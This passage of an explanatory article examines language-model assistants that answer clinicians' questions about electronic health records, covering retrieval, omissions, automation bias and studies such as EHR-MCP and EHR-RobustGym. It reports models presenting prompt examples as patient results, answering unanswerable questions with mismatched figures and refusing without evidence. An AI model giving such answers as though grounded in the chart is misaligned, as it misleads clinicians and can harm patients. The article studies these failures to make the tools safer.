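# Language models between clinicians and patient records: risks for clinical decision support

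## What happens between a clinician's question and the model's answer

An electronic health record (EHR), which staff often call the chart, is a hospital's digital file on a patient. It holds notes, test results, medication lists, orders and letters. A growing number of hospitals now let clinicians ask a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, about a patient's chart instead of searching it by hand. The clinician may then see only the parts of the record that the answer contains.

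Charts are hard to search partly because of how they developed. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), Yi, Brown and colleagues trace the American version to the HITECH Act of 2009, a federal law that tied billions of dollars in Medicare and Medicaid incentives to the use of certified record software. They argue that the resulting files were shaped by billing, administration and regulation, whereas a physician revises a picture of the patient from one visit to the next. Piecing together that picture from the files takes time. Srinath Adusumalli, a cardiologist and the chief health information officer at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, has 30 minutes with each patient. He goes through their charts the day before, moving between tabs of old appointments, laboratory results, imaging and scanned documents from other hospitals, according to Trang (2026), in *Why some hospitals are making their own ChatGPTs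 for patient records*, a report for the health news outlet STAT.

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations to help them decide on care. Early versions followed rules written by programmers. If a rule said that two drugs interact, for example, the software raised an alert whenever a doctor ordered both. A record assistant is a tool based on a language model that clinicians use to question or summarise a patient's record. Stanford University's *AI lets clinicians 'chat' with medical records* (2025) describes ChatEHR, an assistant that Stanford's hospitals built for themselves, which clinicians can use to ask about a patient's history or request a summary of the whole chart. Such a tool can affect care without recommending anything, because clinicians decide on the facts in front of them. It also raises a safety concern that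 the older alerts did not, because anyone who doubts an alert can look up the rule behind it, whereas an assistant has no fixed rule for most questions and what counts as an answer can change with the wording of the question.

### Seven steps behind a short answer

Suppose a doctor is about to put a needle into a patient's lower back to draw spinal fluid (a lumbar puncture) and asks the assistant, "Is she on a blood thinner?" If she is, the needle could cause bleeding that presses on the nerves of the spine, so the answer may decide whether the procedure goes ahead. Products differ and some merge steps, but answering the question takes roughly seven: identifying the patient, choosing sources and a time range, retrieving the records, reading them, composing an answer, displaying it and checking it.

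To identify the patient, an assistant inside the record software can take "she" to mean whoever's chart is open. But a woman who changed her surname, or who had her heart treated across town, may have two files, and the doctor cannot see whether the assistant searches both.

Products differ in which sources they search. The physician CT Lin, in conference notes on a chart summariser at Hartford (Lin (2026), *Epic UGM FOMO generator SF03 tale of 2 environments*), recorded that the version shown drew mainly on clinical notes. Epic, the largest American vendor of record software, planned a conversational search that would also use orders, medications, imaging and billing data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*. Penn's assistant also searches images and scanned documents, as Penn Medicine's *Chart Hero* explains. If the only record of a patient's warfarin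 is a scanned letter from an outside clinic, Penn's assistant has a chance of finding it, but the Hartford summariser probably does not. The time range matters as much. A search limited to the past twelve months will miss a drug that was started six years ago and that another clinic has renewed ever since, and the clinician can't tell from a plain "No" how far back the search went.

Retrieval is the step that selects which parts of the record the model gets to read. Data can reach the model by three routes.

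The simplest method is to give the model the whole record along with the question. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens, which are pieces of words. If the chart fits, no one has to select anything, although the model may still miss a line among hundreds of pages. If it doesn't fit, the software has to cut something, and the doctor doesn't learn what. Cutting the oldest notes first, a natural choice, can remove a patient's clotting history.

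Retrieval by similarity avoids the limit. Software splits the record into passages and converts the question and each passage into long lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common measure of closeness between the question's list q and a passage's list p is the cosine of the angle between them, (q · p) / (|q| |p|), which equals 1 when the two point the same way. The model then receives only the top-scoring passages, perhaps twenty, with no visible sign of the cut-off. The passages that most resemble the question may not be the ones that answer it. A long paragraph about her mother's blood thinners may score higher than the short line "Eliquis held Tues", which uses a brand name for the anticoagulant apixaban and shares no word with what the doctor typed.

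The third route is the tool call, a request the model writes to fetch data from another system, such as the prescription database. Many of these requests use FHIR, the standard format and interface through which health record systems exchange data. The other system returns only what the request specifies. In FHIR, a prescription has a status such as active, on hold, stopped or completed, so a request for active prescriptions will not return one that a colleague stopped yesterday. That is correct for a list of current medicines, but it may be dangerous when a doctor is about to insert a spinal needle, because warfarin keeps working for days after the last dose. Whether a stopped prescription matters depends on why the doctor is asking, and the question did not include the reason. Products can also combine the routes, which makes it even harder to tell from outside why a fact did not reach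 the model.

The model then reads the passages it has received, which may disagree. For example, apixaban may be active on the medication list, while a cardiology note from four days ago contains an instruction to hold it and an admission note copied forward from last year still lists warfarin. To answer, the model has to give one of these entries more weight than the others. The doctor cannot see which entry that was, or whether it was given more weight because it was the newest or because it came from a structured list.

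To answer, the model has to decide what the words of the question mean. Strictly, a blood thinner is an anticoagulant, a drug such as apixaban, warfarin or heparin that slows clotting. Many people also use the phrase for aspirin and clopidogrel, which act on platelets and matter before some procedures. "On" is ambiguous too: a doctor may have prescribed the drug, a pharmacy may have dispensed it, or the patient may have taken it this morning. A one-word reply doesn't show which meanings the model used. This is an unstated interpretation, a choice the model makes about what a question means, or which data count, that its answer does not disclose. The filter on active prescriptions was another. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026), Epic plans for its clinical assistant, Art, to handle "inferred questions" drawn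 from the conversation in the consulting room as well as direct ones. Inferred questions leave more room for unstated interpretations because the clinician has not chosen the wording.

The display's designer decides what clinicians see at once and what they must click to see. A caveat the model wrote, such as "the list may be out of date", can end up hidden beneath the main answer. Penn's tool links each fact to the progress note, scan or laboratory result it came from. These citations help a great deal with the facts the answer includes.

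The clinician can then check the answer by opening a citation. A second program can also compare each statement with its source. Penn's team has looked at adding one, but Yevgeniy Gitelman, who heads custom software at Penn's innovation centre, told Trang that the extra step would slow the tool down and might put people off using it. Users may also not realise that such a program might check the answer only against the passages that retrieval selected. If so, it will approve an answer that matches those passages but is wrong about the patient.

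### Wrong statements and missing ones

A model's answer can fail in three ways, which call for different kinds of checking. Suppose a patient's record shows that she takes apixaban twice a day. If the answer says she takes it once a day, it contradicts the record, which is an inaccuracy. If the answer adds that she once had a stroke, and nothing in the chart supports this, that is a hallucination. Both are unsupported claims. Trang reports that Stanford's team, in its own review of ChatEHR's summaries, counted errors such as events in the wrong order, actions credited to the wrong person and mixed-up numbers as inaccuracies. The third failure is an omission, in which the answer leaves out clinically important information that is in the record. For example, a summary could list her diabetes and blood pressure tablets correctly but leave out the apixaban, and every sentence in it would still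 be true.

A busy reader can catch an unsupported claim with one look-up, by following the link and seeing that the source does not support it. An omission is harder to catch because it leaves nothing on the screen to check. The only sure way to find it is to read the chart, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

A false "No" contradicts the record and so counts as an inaccuracy, but it usually arises as an omission does, from something that never reached the model. It is also about as hard to check as an omission, because it rests on an absence and there is no passage to cite. Absence from twenty passages is much weaker evidence than absence from the whole chart. Yi and colleagues treat reasoning from absence as a separate ability. In their survey of 85 publications on AI and health records, they recorded "absence reasoning" only where a system explicitly used missing observations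 or negative findings as evidence, and they conclude that most systems do not represent it.

### Automation bias

Whether anyone catches these failures depends on the reader, and research on how readers of machine output behave is older than language models. It began largely in aviation, within human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, in place of one's own checking. The formal definition comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, whom *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes: people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Two kinds of error follow. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice. In an omission error, a person fails to act because no warning came. (The second term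 describes a lapse by the human. In what follows, "omission" on its own means a gap in the model's answer, though the one readily leads to the other.)

Some of the early evidence comes from Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), whose *Does automation bias decision-making?* compared people doing a flight-simulator task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the study had 80 student volunteers, half of them with the aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it did better. Another experiment, published as *Automation*, presented exactly the same events to people with and without an aid and traced the omission errors to the presence of the aid. This is evidence against the explanation that people simply get lazy at monitoring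 tasks, with or without a computer. On every event where the aid worked properly, the people who had it did modestly better.

The same trade-off appears in medicine. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) tested people who prescribed with and without software alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8 per cent, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6 per cent. When the software failed to flag a real problem, participants missed 28.7 per cent more errors than people without alerts, and most of the errors they missed were serious. Omission errors outnumbered commission errors overall, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the three conditions, an easy task with interruptions. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease consultation, cites a study of commission errors that resembles the doctor's question about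 blood thinners. In that study, automated heart tracings wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that doctors often treat with anticoagulants. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 per cent patients received unnecessary rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that calling this behaviour over-reliance may misdescribe its cause, and that training and new procedures leave some of the mechanisms untouched. They have a point. If an alert system catches nearly every dangerous prescription, the absence of an alert is real evidence that a prescription is safe, and it is reasonable for a busy clinician to check less carefully. An omission from a record assistant's summary is weaker evidence. An alert system checks a known list of dangers, so the absence of an alert has a definite meaning. An assistant that summarises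 a chart without mentioning anticoagulants may have searched for them and found none, or may never have searched.

Reassuring answers are a particular concern for two further reasons. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians defer most when a machine advises that a case is normal. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body, warns that people monitor a system less well when it rarely fails, which it calls automation complacency, and so may miss the few errors that occur. Both findings apply when a tool that has been right all month gives the answer "No, she is not on a blood thinner."

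### From a wrong answer to a harmful act

A wrong answer does no harm until someone relies on it. A rough chain ties the pieces together:

harmful acts = answers × chance of an error that matters × chance that nobody notices it × chance that someone acts on it

The numbers in this example are invented. A hospital's assistants give 50,000 answers a month, and one in 50, or 1,000, has an error that could change a patient's care. Clinicians overlook six in ten of these errors, or 600, and act on one in ten of those they overlook, which results in 60 harmful acts a month. "Acting" has to include leaving something undone, such as not postponing a lumbar puncture, or the estimate would leave out most of the harm that omissions cause.

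Each probability in the chain applies only to the cases that remain after the previous step, and changing one probability can change the others. If a better model halves the error rate but clinicians respond by checking less, harm falls by less than half. Omissions are also more likely to go unnoticed than wrong doses, so a single average for all errors understates how often omissions are missed. Doctors who search charts by hand miss things as well, so finding out whether the hospital is better or worse off with the assistant requires the same calculation for the hospital without it.

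Real values for the middle terms are scarce. Trang reports that most generative AI tools in health care rely on users to catch errors and send feedback. That feedback leaves out the errors nobody notices, which are the ones the chain depends on. Stanford did measure unsupported claims in ChatEHR's summaries, but its chief data scientist, Nigam Shah, told Trang that "nobody knows" whether the rates were high or low.

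### How many answers

Hospitals and vendors have published much more about the first term. Epic holds 43.7 per cent of the American market for acute-care record software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), so its figures come closest to an industry total. In early 2026 Epic reported that its chart summaries were used more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the November 2025 level. By August more than 300 health systems had the clinician and nurse summaries. These are the company's own counts, and they do not show how many summaries a clinician read closely or relied on. In an Epic survey, 68 per cent of users said that visit summaries which included notes from other organisations had shown them information they would not otherwise have found. This is a real benefit if the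 finding holds up, but users cannot report what the summaries left out.

A tool can be heavily used overall but very unevenly across groups of clinicians. In the Hartford pilot that Lin describes, outpatient clinicians soon used the summary much less, while the inpatient team was delighted with it, especially its draft account of a patient's hospital stay.

Open-ended questioning started on a smaller scale. Trang found that in mid-January 2026, 1,450 of about 7,000 eligible clinicians were using ChatEHR, and around 70 at Penn were testing Chart Hero. A hospital in Brussels had built a similar tool, and Duke Health and the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia were developing their own. Building one took modest resources for institutions of that size. At Stanford, which had a 900-person IT department, three full-time employees built a prototype in about four months and piloted it for another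 three or four. Ashley Beecy, chief AI officer at the Californian health system Sutter Health, expected the vendors to make conversational search a standard part of record software. Shah doubted that they would do so easily, or in a form that met Stanford's needs.

In March Epic began a pilot at Tampa General Hospital in which a physician can question the chart aloud, Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) reported. In August Ochsner Health in Louisiana became the first health system to go live with Ergo Visit, which compiles and summarises the record for outpatient appointments, Hughes reports in *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (2026). The same month STAT's *How health systems are embracing chatbots to query and summarize patient records* (2026) described several large health systems rolling out chatbots for patient records. Its opening lines, reprinted in KFF Health News' *Morning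 Briefing* (2026), describe a far harder problem than a medication list. Six people at Stanford had failed to identify a patient's cancer from a biopsy after staining the cells 70 times, and a physician new to the case was trying out ChatEHR.

Since the autumn, requests and data have also passed between the record software and outside applications. On 1 September OpenAI announced a connection between ChatGPT and Epic, in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026). In October Epic began letting its own AI agents fetch information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications, according to Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*.

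## Assistants that fetch the data themselves: EHR-MCP and ChatGPT connected to Epic

When a clinician asks ChatGPT about a patient in Epic, the model fetches the data through tool calls. The software gives the model the question and a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and the details it needs, called arguments. A laboratory tool might need a patient number, a start date and an end date. The model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. Ordinary software runs the request and returns the results as text. The model reads them, then either makes another request or writes its answer.

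Hospitals can give the model more or less freedom in this loop. They can provide ready-made tools, in which programmers have already written the database query and the model supplies only the arguments. Or they can let the model write the whole query, usually in SQL, the standard database query language. The model then also determines which tables to search, how to match a drug's name and what to count.

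### Two queries for the latest potassium

Too much or too little potassium in the blood can disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally. The normal range is roughly 3.5 to 5.0 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Suppose a doctor asks at one in the afternoon, "What's her latest potassium?", and the record holds these four results, all invented:

| Sample taken | Result filed | Source | Potassium (mmol/L) | Comment |
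|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday 15:00 | Today 12:05 | Outside clinic | 4.4 | |
| Today 06:00 | Today 07:10 | Hospital laboratory | 3.3 | |
| Today 09:30 | Today 10:40 | Hospital laboratory | 6.3 | Haemolysed, please repeat |
| Today 11:15 | Today 11:20 | Bedside analyser | 3.2 | |

The potassium result of 6.3 is almost certainly false. Red blood cells contain a lot of potassium, and when they burst in the tube (haemolysis), the potassium leaks into the fluid the laboratory measures. The outside clinic's result reached the record last, but it comes from blood drawn yesterday. The best answer is the bedside reading of 3.2, which is low and agrees with the early morning sample.

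A model could reasonably write this query:

```
SELECT value FROM lab_results
WHERE patient_id = 1042 AND test = 'potassium'
ORDER BY sample_taken DESC LIMIT 1
```

It searches the hospital laboratory's table, sorts the results with the newest sample first and keeps the top row, which is 6.3. The model could just as reasonably write this one:

```
SELECT value FROM all_results
WHERE patient_id = 1042 AND test = 'potassium'
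ORDER BY result_filed DESC LIMIT 1
```

This query searches every source and sorts by the time the result arrived, so it returns 4.4. A programmer could defend either query. The first leaves out bedside analysers, which are often less precise than the laboratory's, and the second avoids missing outside results. Neither requests the comment column, so the model doesn't receive the note that one sample was spoiled.

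If the assistant replies "Her latest potassium is 6.3 mmol/L", the doctor may give insulin with glucose, which drives potassium into the cells, to a patient who already has too little in her blood. If it replies "4.4", the doctor may do nothing when she needs a supplement. Both errors come from an unstated interpretation of "latest". Neither number is hallucinated, and a link to the source would lead to a genuine result with the same number. A slightly longer answer would expose the error: "3.2 on the bedside analyser at 11:15. The laboratory reported 6.3 at 09:30, but from a haemolysed sample."

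### Ready-made tools at a Tokyo hospital

*EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) tested ready-made tools on real records at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced for connecting models to outside tools. The team built five tools. Four retrieved basic patient details, laboratory results, bacterial cultures and antibiotics, and the fifth calculated kidney function. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, chose which to use. The tools read from a data warehouse that copied the hospital's records every 24 hours, so even a perfect query for the latest potassium result could miss that day's results.

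All eight patients had received the antibiotic vancomycin for bloodstream infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium. The six tasks came from the work of the hospital's infection control team. Physicians prepared the correct answers by hand, and the model attempted each task ten times per patient. Single answers had to match exactly. Lists were scored with the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A is the model's list and B is the physicians' list. If the physicians listed three dates and the model returned those three plus a wrong one, it would score 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or about 0.86.

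| Task | Tools needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latest body weight | One | Correct for every patient in every run |
| Antibiotics on a given day | One | Correct for every patient in every run |
| White blood cell count nearest a date | One | Seven patients correct in all ten runs, one in five of ten |
| Blood cultures over two months | One | Species all correct; for one patient the model included cultures that were not from blood |
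| Kidney function (creatinine clearance) | Three | Correct for all but one patient |
| Days of vancomycin after cultures turned negative | Two | Wrong in all ten runs for some patients |

The model always chose a suitable tool. Its errors came from supplying the wrong arguments or misreading the data it got back. In one run, it needed a white cell count from 22 April 2024 or just before, but requested everything since 1 January. The request matched 2,513 records, above the tool's limit of 1,000, so the model returned an error message suggesting a shorter period. This failure is harmless in that nobody could mistake it for a result.

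A run on kidney function produced a more dangerous error. The calculation needs a blood creatinine level, but the model requested laboratory results only for 28 May, when the hospital had tested the patient's urine but not the blood. It then answered with a clearance of 21.5 millilitres per minute, a number the researchers had put in the prompt as an example of the format they wanted. In a successful run on the same patient, the model widened the search by a day, found a creatinine of 0.86 mg/dL and calculated a normal clearance of 113.6. A clearance of 21.5 would mean badly damaged kidneys, and doctors would usually respond with a much lower dose of vancomycin, in this case for a patient with a serious infection. In another case, when antibiotic data were unavailable, the model reported that the patient had received the two drugs used as examples in the prompt.

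The vancomycin task was difficult partly because of how it was defined. The Japanese prompt defined a negative day as one on which every blood culture was negative. The English prompt did not define the term, so a model reading it had to decide how to classify a day with one positive and one negative sample.

Masayoshi and colleagues describe performance on the simple tasks as near-perfect, which is fair for what they tested, but a test on eight patients cannot rule out a fairly common failure. A tool that fails for 31 per cent of patients would still succeed with all eight about one time in twenty (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05). The researchers also wrote the questions and specified the format of the answers, which clinicians on a ward won't do.

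### When the model writes the query

Models that write their own queries can fail in more ways. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Precision Querying and Retrieval-Augmented Knowledge Extraction*, Rubio Jan, Wu and Ive (2026) asked two small, older models 30 questions about hospital data, such as the median age of female patients. GPT-4o mini's answers exactly matched the expected ones for half of the questions, and Llama 3 8B's did for 3 per cent.

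More recent models do much better but still make many mistakes. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, November 2026) describes a trial in which 14 physicians used GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026, to question a database of 100 intensive care patients. The physicians could ask whatever they liked, and many asked about groups of patients rather than individuals. The researchers checked 186 answers and judged 134 (72 per cent) correct.

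About a third of the 52 wrong answers came from matching names incorrectly. For example, a search for epinephrine also returned norepinephrine, a different drug, because its name contains "epinephrine". Other queries counted admissions instead of patients or added unrequested conditions. Some kept a dose only if its order and administration times were identical, which excluded most of the valid records. In about a quarter of the wrong answers, the model had repeated a mistake from earlier in the conversation, such as a wrongly defined group of patients.

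Thirteen of the 14 physicians still found the tool much more satisfying than a version that took one question at a time, and ten trusted its results more. But someone who saw only the final number would not notice anything wrong with these queries, so users' satisfaction is weak evidence that a tool answers correctly.

### Questions the record cannot answer

Sometimes the correct response is that the record does not contain the answer. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognise this, using pairs of questions about a database of 365,000 hospital patients. Both questions in a pair have the same purpose, but one has a single condition changed so that the data do not meet it. The necessary record may be missing, a value in it may be blank or contradict the question, or the events may have happened in the wrong order.

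In one example, the question is what insulin dose a patient first received after her potassium first rose above 6.0 mmol/L. The record shows 10 units of insulin at 09:00 and a high potassium result at 10:00, with no insulin after that. "10 units" is plausible but wrong, because that dose came before the result.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions (%) | Correct on unanswerable questions (%) |
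|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4 | 58.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7 | 28.5 |
| Average of all seven models tested | 62.2 | 37.9 |

The table is a poor guide to which company's model is best, because GPT-5.4 ran at its highest reasoning setting while Claude ran with extended reasoning off. OpenAI has also released newer models since GPT-5.4. The more useful finding is the drop from the first column to the second, which all seven models showed.

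A refusal counted only if the model had retrieved evidence that justified it. GPT-4.1 declined 80.6 per cent of the unanswerable questions, but only 35.3 per cent of those refusals had such evidence. The same model did very well in Tokyo. The questions there were easier, so the two scores are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that good ready-made tools can handle much of the work that a model does badly.

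Asking the same question again may also change the answer. GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once in four attempts on 82.4 per cent of questions, but succeeded all four times on only 44.5 per cent.

A model that doesn't decline an unanswerable question may return a real number that answers a different question. *M3* (2025) describes a test of gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, on 100 unanswerable questions. The model declined 69. In 12 cases it matched the question to the wrong part of the database, ran a query that worked and presented the result as the answer. In 15 more it answered from general knowledge. Training models to reason at length did not solve this problem at first and may have made it worse. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues found in *AbstentionBench* (2025) that such training reduced models' ability to decline by an average of 24 per cent, on questions from many fields besides medicine.

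### Experts who know where to look

Even a very capable model cannot apply a definition that the clinician has in mind but doesn't state. For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (September 2026), Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues spent eight months with seven cancer research teams in the United States. Together they built Libretto, a tool in which researchers describe a piece of information and a language model extracts it from the notes of thousands of patients. The teams attempted 14 extraction tasks and ran into significant obstacles in 12.

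Finding the stage of a patient's cancer, a measure of how far it has spread, was among the hardest tasks. The researchers had expected some tasks to be easy because they had done them by hand for years, and one of them thought this one would be simple. But a surgeon's examination and a pathologist's report can give different stages, and the stage can change as the disease progresses, so the correct answer depends on whose assessment is used and from what date. Open-ended questions, such as why a patient never had a colonoscopy, were easier because the model could answer them in free text.

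The researchers also decided which sources to trust using criteria they had never had to write down. One would never take a diagnosis date from a clinician's note, because such notes are not always accurate, and relied on the pathology specimen or the date of surgery instead. Another trusted the diagnostic section of a pathology report over the clinical history in the same report. An instruction to read only the diagnostic section helped, but not every report had such a section.

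Sivaraman and colleagues saw no hallucinations in any of the seven projects. The problems came from true statements that didn't answer the researcher's question. One early prompt produced more than 300 extractions for a single patient, most of them redundant. The software also split long notes into pieces, and when a piece didn't mention the subject in question, the model sometimes recorded a negative finding.

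These researchers had months to refine their definitions and could inspect the results, while a doctor with a patient waiting types one short question and moves on. However, a question about one patient usually involves fewer definitions than a study of thousands.

### A fixed selection in Brussels

*Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, by Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, describes a chatbot at the Saint-Luc university hospital in Brussels for which ordinary software, not the model, selects the patient's data. Every prompt includes the patient's allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and immunisations, each with the date of its entry. The software then adds up to 20 of the hospital's own documents, within a limit of 50,000 characters. It takes only the ten most recent documents from other hospitals, and these must be discharge letters, consultations or imaging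 reports. The chatbot runs on Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model. A version of that model came last among the seven that Qiao and colleagues tested, scoring 16.7 per cent on answerable questions. In Brussels, however, the model doesn't have to write database queries to read a chart.

A fixed rule still omits information, but the hospital can at least state what it omits. An old operation described only in the eleventh most recent outside letter will not reach the model, whatever the doctor asks. In a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, omission was the most common reason users gave for a bad rating (six cases). One physician noticed that the chatbot seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology, and the team traced a missing pathology result to faulty indexing.

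The hospital then opened the chatbot to all its clinicians, who held 14,910 conversations with it between May and October 2025. They rated fewer than 1 per cent of its answers. Griot and colleagues conclude that voluntary feedback is not enough to monitor such a tool, and suggest reviewing samples of conversations or having a second model check for unsafe answers.

### What "read-only" means in ChatGPT's connection to Epic

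OpenAI's connection to Epic, announced on 1 September 2026, brings this way of working to much larger institutions. The launch partners include HCA Healthcare, Cedars-Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Clinicians can bring chart data into ChatGPT or, at some hospitals, open ChatGPT inside Epic. OpenAI suggests questions such as "What has changed since this patient's last visit?" The answer depends on whether the model counts a telephone call or a blood test as a visit, and on which changes it treats as important enough to mention.

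OpenAI's help page *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes the connection as read-only for now, so ChatGPT cannot update the record, place orders or message patients. Users sign in with their own Epic accounts, and the plugin can open only the charts they already have permission to see. It fetches data through FHIR and can fetch only the kinds of data the hospital has approved. Fierce Healthcare's *ChatGPT for Healthcare unveils new integrations with Epic, public health data sources* also reported that the connection writes nothing back.

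These limits prevent some serious accidents. A model that misreads a potassium result cannot order insulin, and a false statement in its answer cannot enter the chart unless a person puts it there. But a doctor can still act on the wrong potassium value, or paste a faulty summary into a note that colleagues will later read. Read-only access also doesn't prevent omissions. If a hospital hasn't approved access to one type of document, ChatGPT may give an incomplete answer that looks complete.

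The plugin could also retrieve the wrong patient's chart. In the help page's examples, the clinician types a medical record number or the patient's full name. Two patients can share a name, and a doctor in a large hospital may have permission to open both charts. The page does not explain how the plugin tells them apart. A record number is safer, though a clinician can mistype it. Opening ChatGPT from within the patient's chart would avoid the problem, provided the software passes the patient's identity to ChatGPT.

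The "read-only" restriction also applies only to the link to Epic. The same ChatGPT workspace can connect to other services, such as Slack and SharePoint. OpenAI warns that enabling the plugin does not by itself bring every use under the hospital's privacy contract, and it advises clinicians to check the source record and the relevant dates before relying on an answer.

### The 39 ratings that were not "safe"

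OpenAI tested ChatGPT with connected records by having physicians rate its responses across 27 uses, including medication reviews, timelines and handover summaries. In 4,363 ratings, the physicians rated 99.1 per cent of responses safe. The remaining 0.9 per cent is about 39 ratings.

The significance of the 39 unfavourable ratings depends on how they were distributed among the 27 uses, which averaged about 162 ratings each. Spread evenly, they would amount to one or two per use. If they all concerned medication reviews, and that use had an average number of ratings, nearly a quarter of its ratings would be unfavourable. OpenAI published only the overall figure, and did not describe what was wrong with those responses or say whether several physicians had rated the same one.

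In the announcement, OpenAI also did not define "safe" or say whether the raters could see the full chart. Raters without the chart could spot dangerous advice but not omissions. OpenAI gave no omission rate, and did not say whether the charts belonged to real patients or how often physicians searching by hand would have made comparable errors. The 99.1 per cent therefore shows that physicians seldom objected to what they saw, but not how often the answers were complete.

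The announcement also reports that more than 93 per cent of responses had "good" or better accuracy, but this result concerns public sources such as drug labels and trial registers and does not measure how well ChatGPT reads a chart.

Hospitals may provide some of the missing evidence. UCSF Health in San Francisco, the pilot partner, said in September that it was working with frontline staff to validate the tool. Outside researchers, among them Lee's and Qiao's teams, have also tested OpenAI's models on patient data, but those models wrote their own queries for research databases. The error rates from these tests do not apply to the Epic connection, which uses different software and may use a newer model. The tests do show which errors a proper test should look for, such as wrong dates, confused drug names and answers to questions that cannot be answered from the chart.

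### Showing the query, asking or declining

The easiest remedy is to show what the software searched. Masayoshi and colleagues suggest displaying the tool's inputs and raw results so that people can check them. The failed kidney calculation would have been easy to catch if the screen had shown that the search covered a single day and found no creatinine. Showing the SQL itself would be little help to most clinicians, and most of Libretto's users could not understand or edit it. The screen could instead show a plain sentence such as "Newest hospital laboratory sample, taken 09:30 today; bedside and outside results not searched." The software should build this sentence from the query it ran, since a model describing its own search afterwards may get it wrong. The software could also let clinicians set the time range or, as Saint-Luc's chatbot does, pick the sources, which would leave fewer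 choices to the model.

The assistant can also ask what the clinician means. Lee and colleagues pooled the conversations from their trial with those from two earlier pilot studies, which used other models. The assistant asked for clarification after 24.8 per cent of the questions that users composed freely, but after only 1.8 per cent of those the researchers had written in advance. Tests with carefully worded questions therefore miss much of the ambiguity of real use. One user asked how many patients received a potassium chloride "prescription (administration)" within six hours of a potassium result of 3.5. The model had to find out whether the user meant that a doctor had ordered the drug or a nurse had given it. Most clarifications took a single round.

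There is some evidence that asking clarifying questions improves answers. *If Only My CGM Could Speak* (2026) describes an assistant for people with diabetes who wear continuous glucose monitors. On 63 ambiguous questions for each of four people, one round of clarification raised the accuracy of the reported values by an average of 4.3 percentage points. But for one person, it sometimes narrowed the search too far. A language model played the user and had access to the underlying data templates, so it probably gave clearer replies than a hurried person would. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark of vague questions about hospital records, also uses a simulated user.

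Some of the physicians in Lee's trial complained of too many clarifying questions. Clarification also works only when the model detects that a question is ambiguous. Of 42 clarifying exchanges, 15 concerned which patients to include and only two concerned which source of data to use. "What's her latest potassium?" sounds clear, so a model might not ask for clarification. A hospital could resolve the ambiguity in advance with a tool that always returns every potassium result from the past day with its source, time and comments.

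Finally, an assistant can decline to answer when it is unsure, but then it helps less often. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) reports this trade-off for GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model. Without filtering, it answered 84 per cent of questions about hospital records, and 48 per cent of those answers were right. When software held back the doubtful answers, it answered 38 per cent of questions with 73 per cent accuracy. At the strictest setting, accuracy reached 95 per cent, but it answered only 3 per cent of questions. A better model would improve the trade-off, but the hospital would still have to decide how many refusals its clinicians will put up with before they stop using the tool.

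When Qiao and colleagues instructed models to check their evidence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by only 6.1 percentage points on unanswerable questions and GPT-5.4 got slightly worse. Training helped much more. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, initially scored 12.1 per cent on answerable questions and 5.9 per cent on unanswerable ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 70.4 and 62.6 per cent, overtaking GPT-5.4 on the unanswerable ones. Including both kinds mattered, because Qwen3-8B, a smaller model trained only on unanswerable questions, got almost none of the answerable ones right.

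## What Epic's chart summariser left out at UC San Diego, and how omissions are detected

Epic's chart summariser works without a typed question, so the software has to select what a clinician needs to know. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports comments from ten physicians who tried an early version at UC San Diego Health. The physicians mentioned missing information about nine times as often as wrong statements.

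Six of the physicians worked in emergency medicine and four in outpatient primary care. They tested the tool on recent patient records in August and September 2024, before the hospital deployed it. The tool ran on the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023, several generations behind today's models. Epic required a positive or negative rating for each of the 208 summaries, and 133 ratings were positive. The physicians also commented on 147 summaries, and two clinical informatics specialists sorted the comments into categories, with more than one category allowed per comment.

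| Type of comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Praise for accurate or relevant content | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Length limit or other technical limit | 27 |
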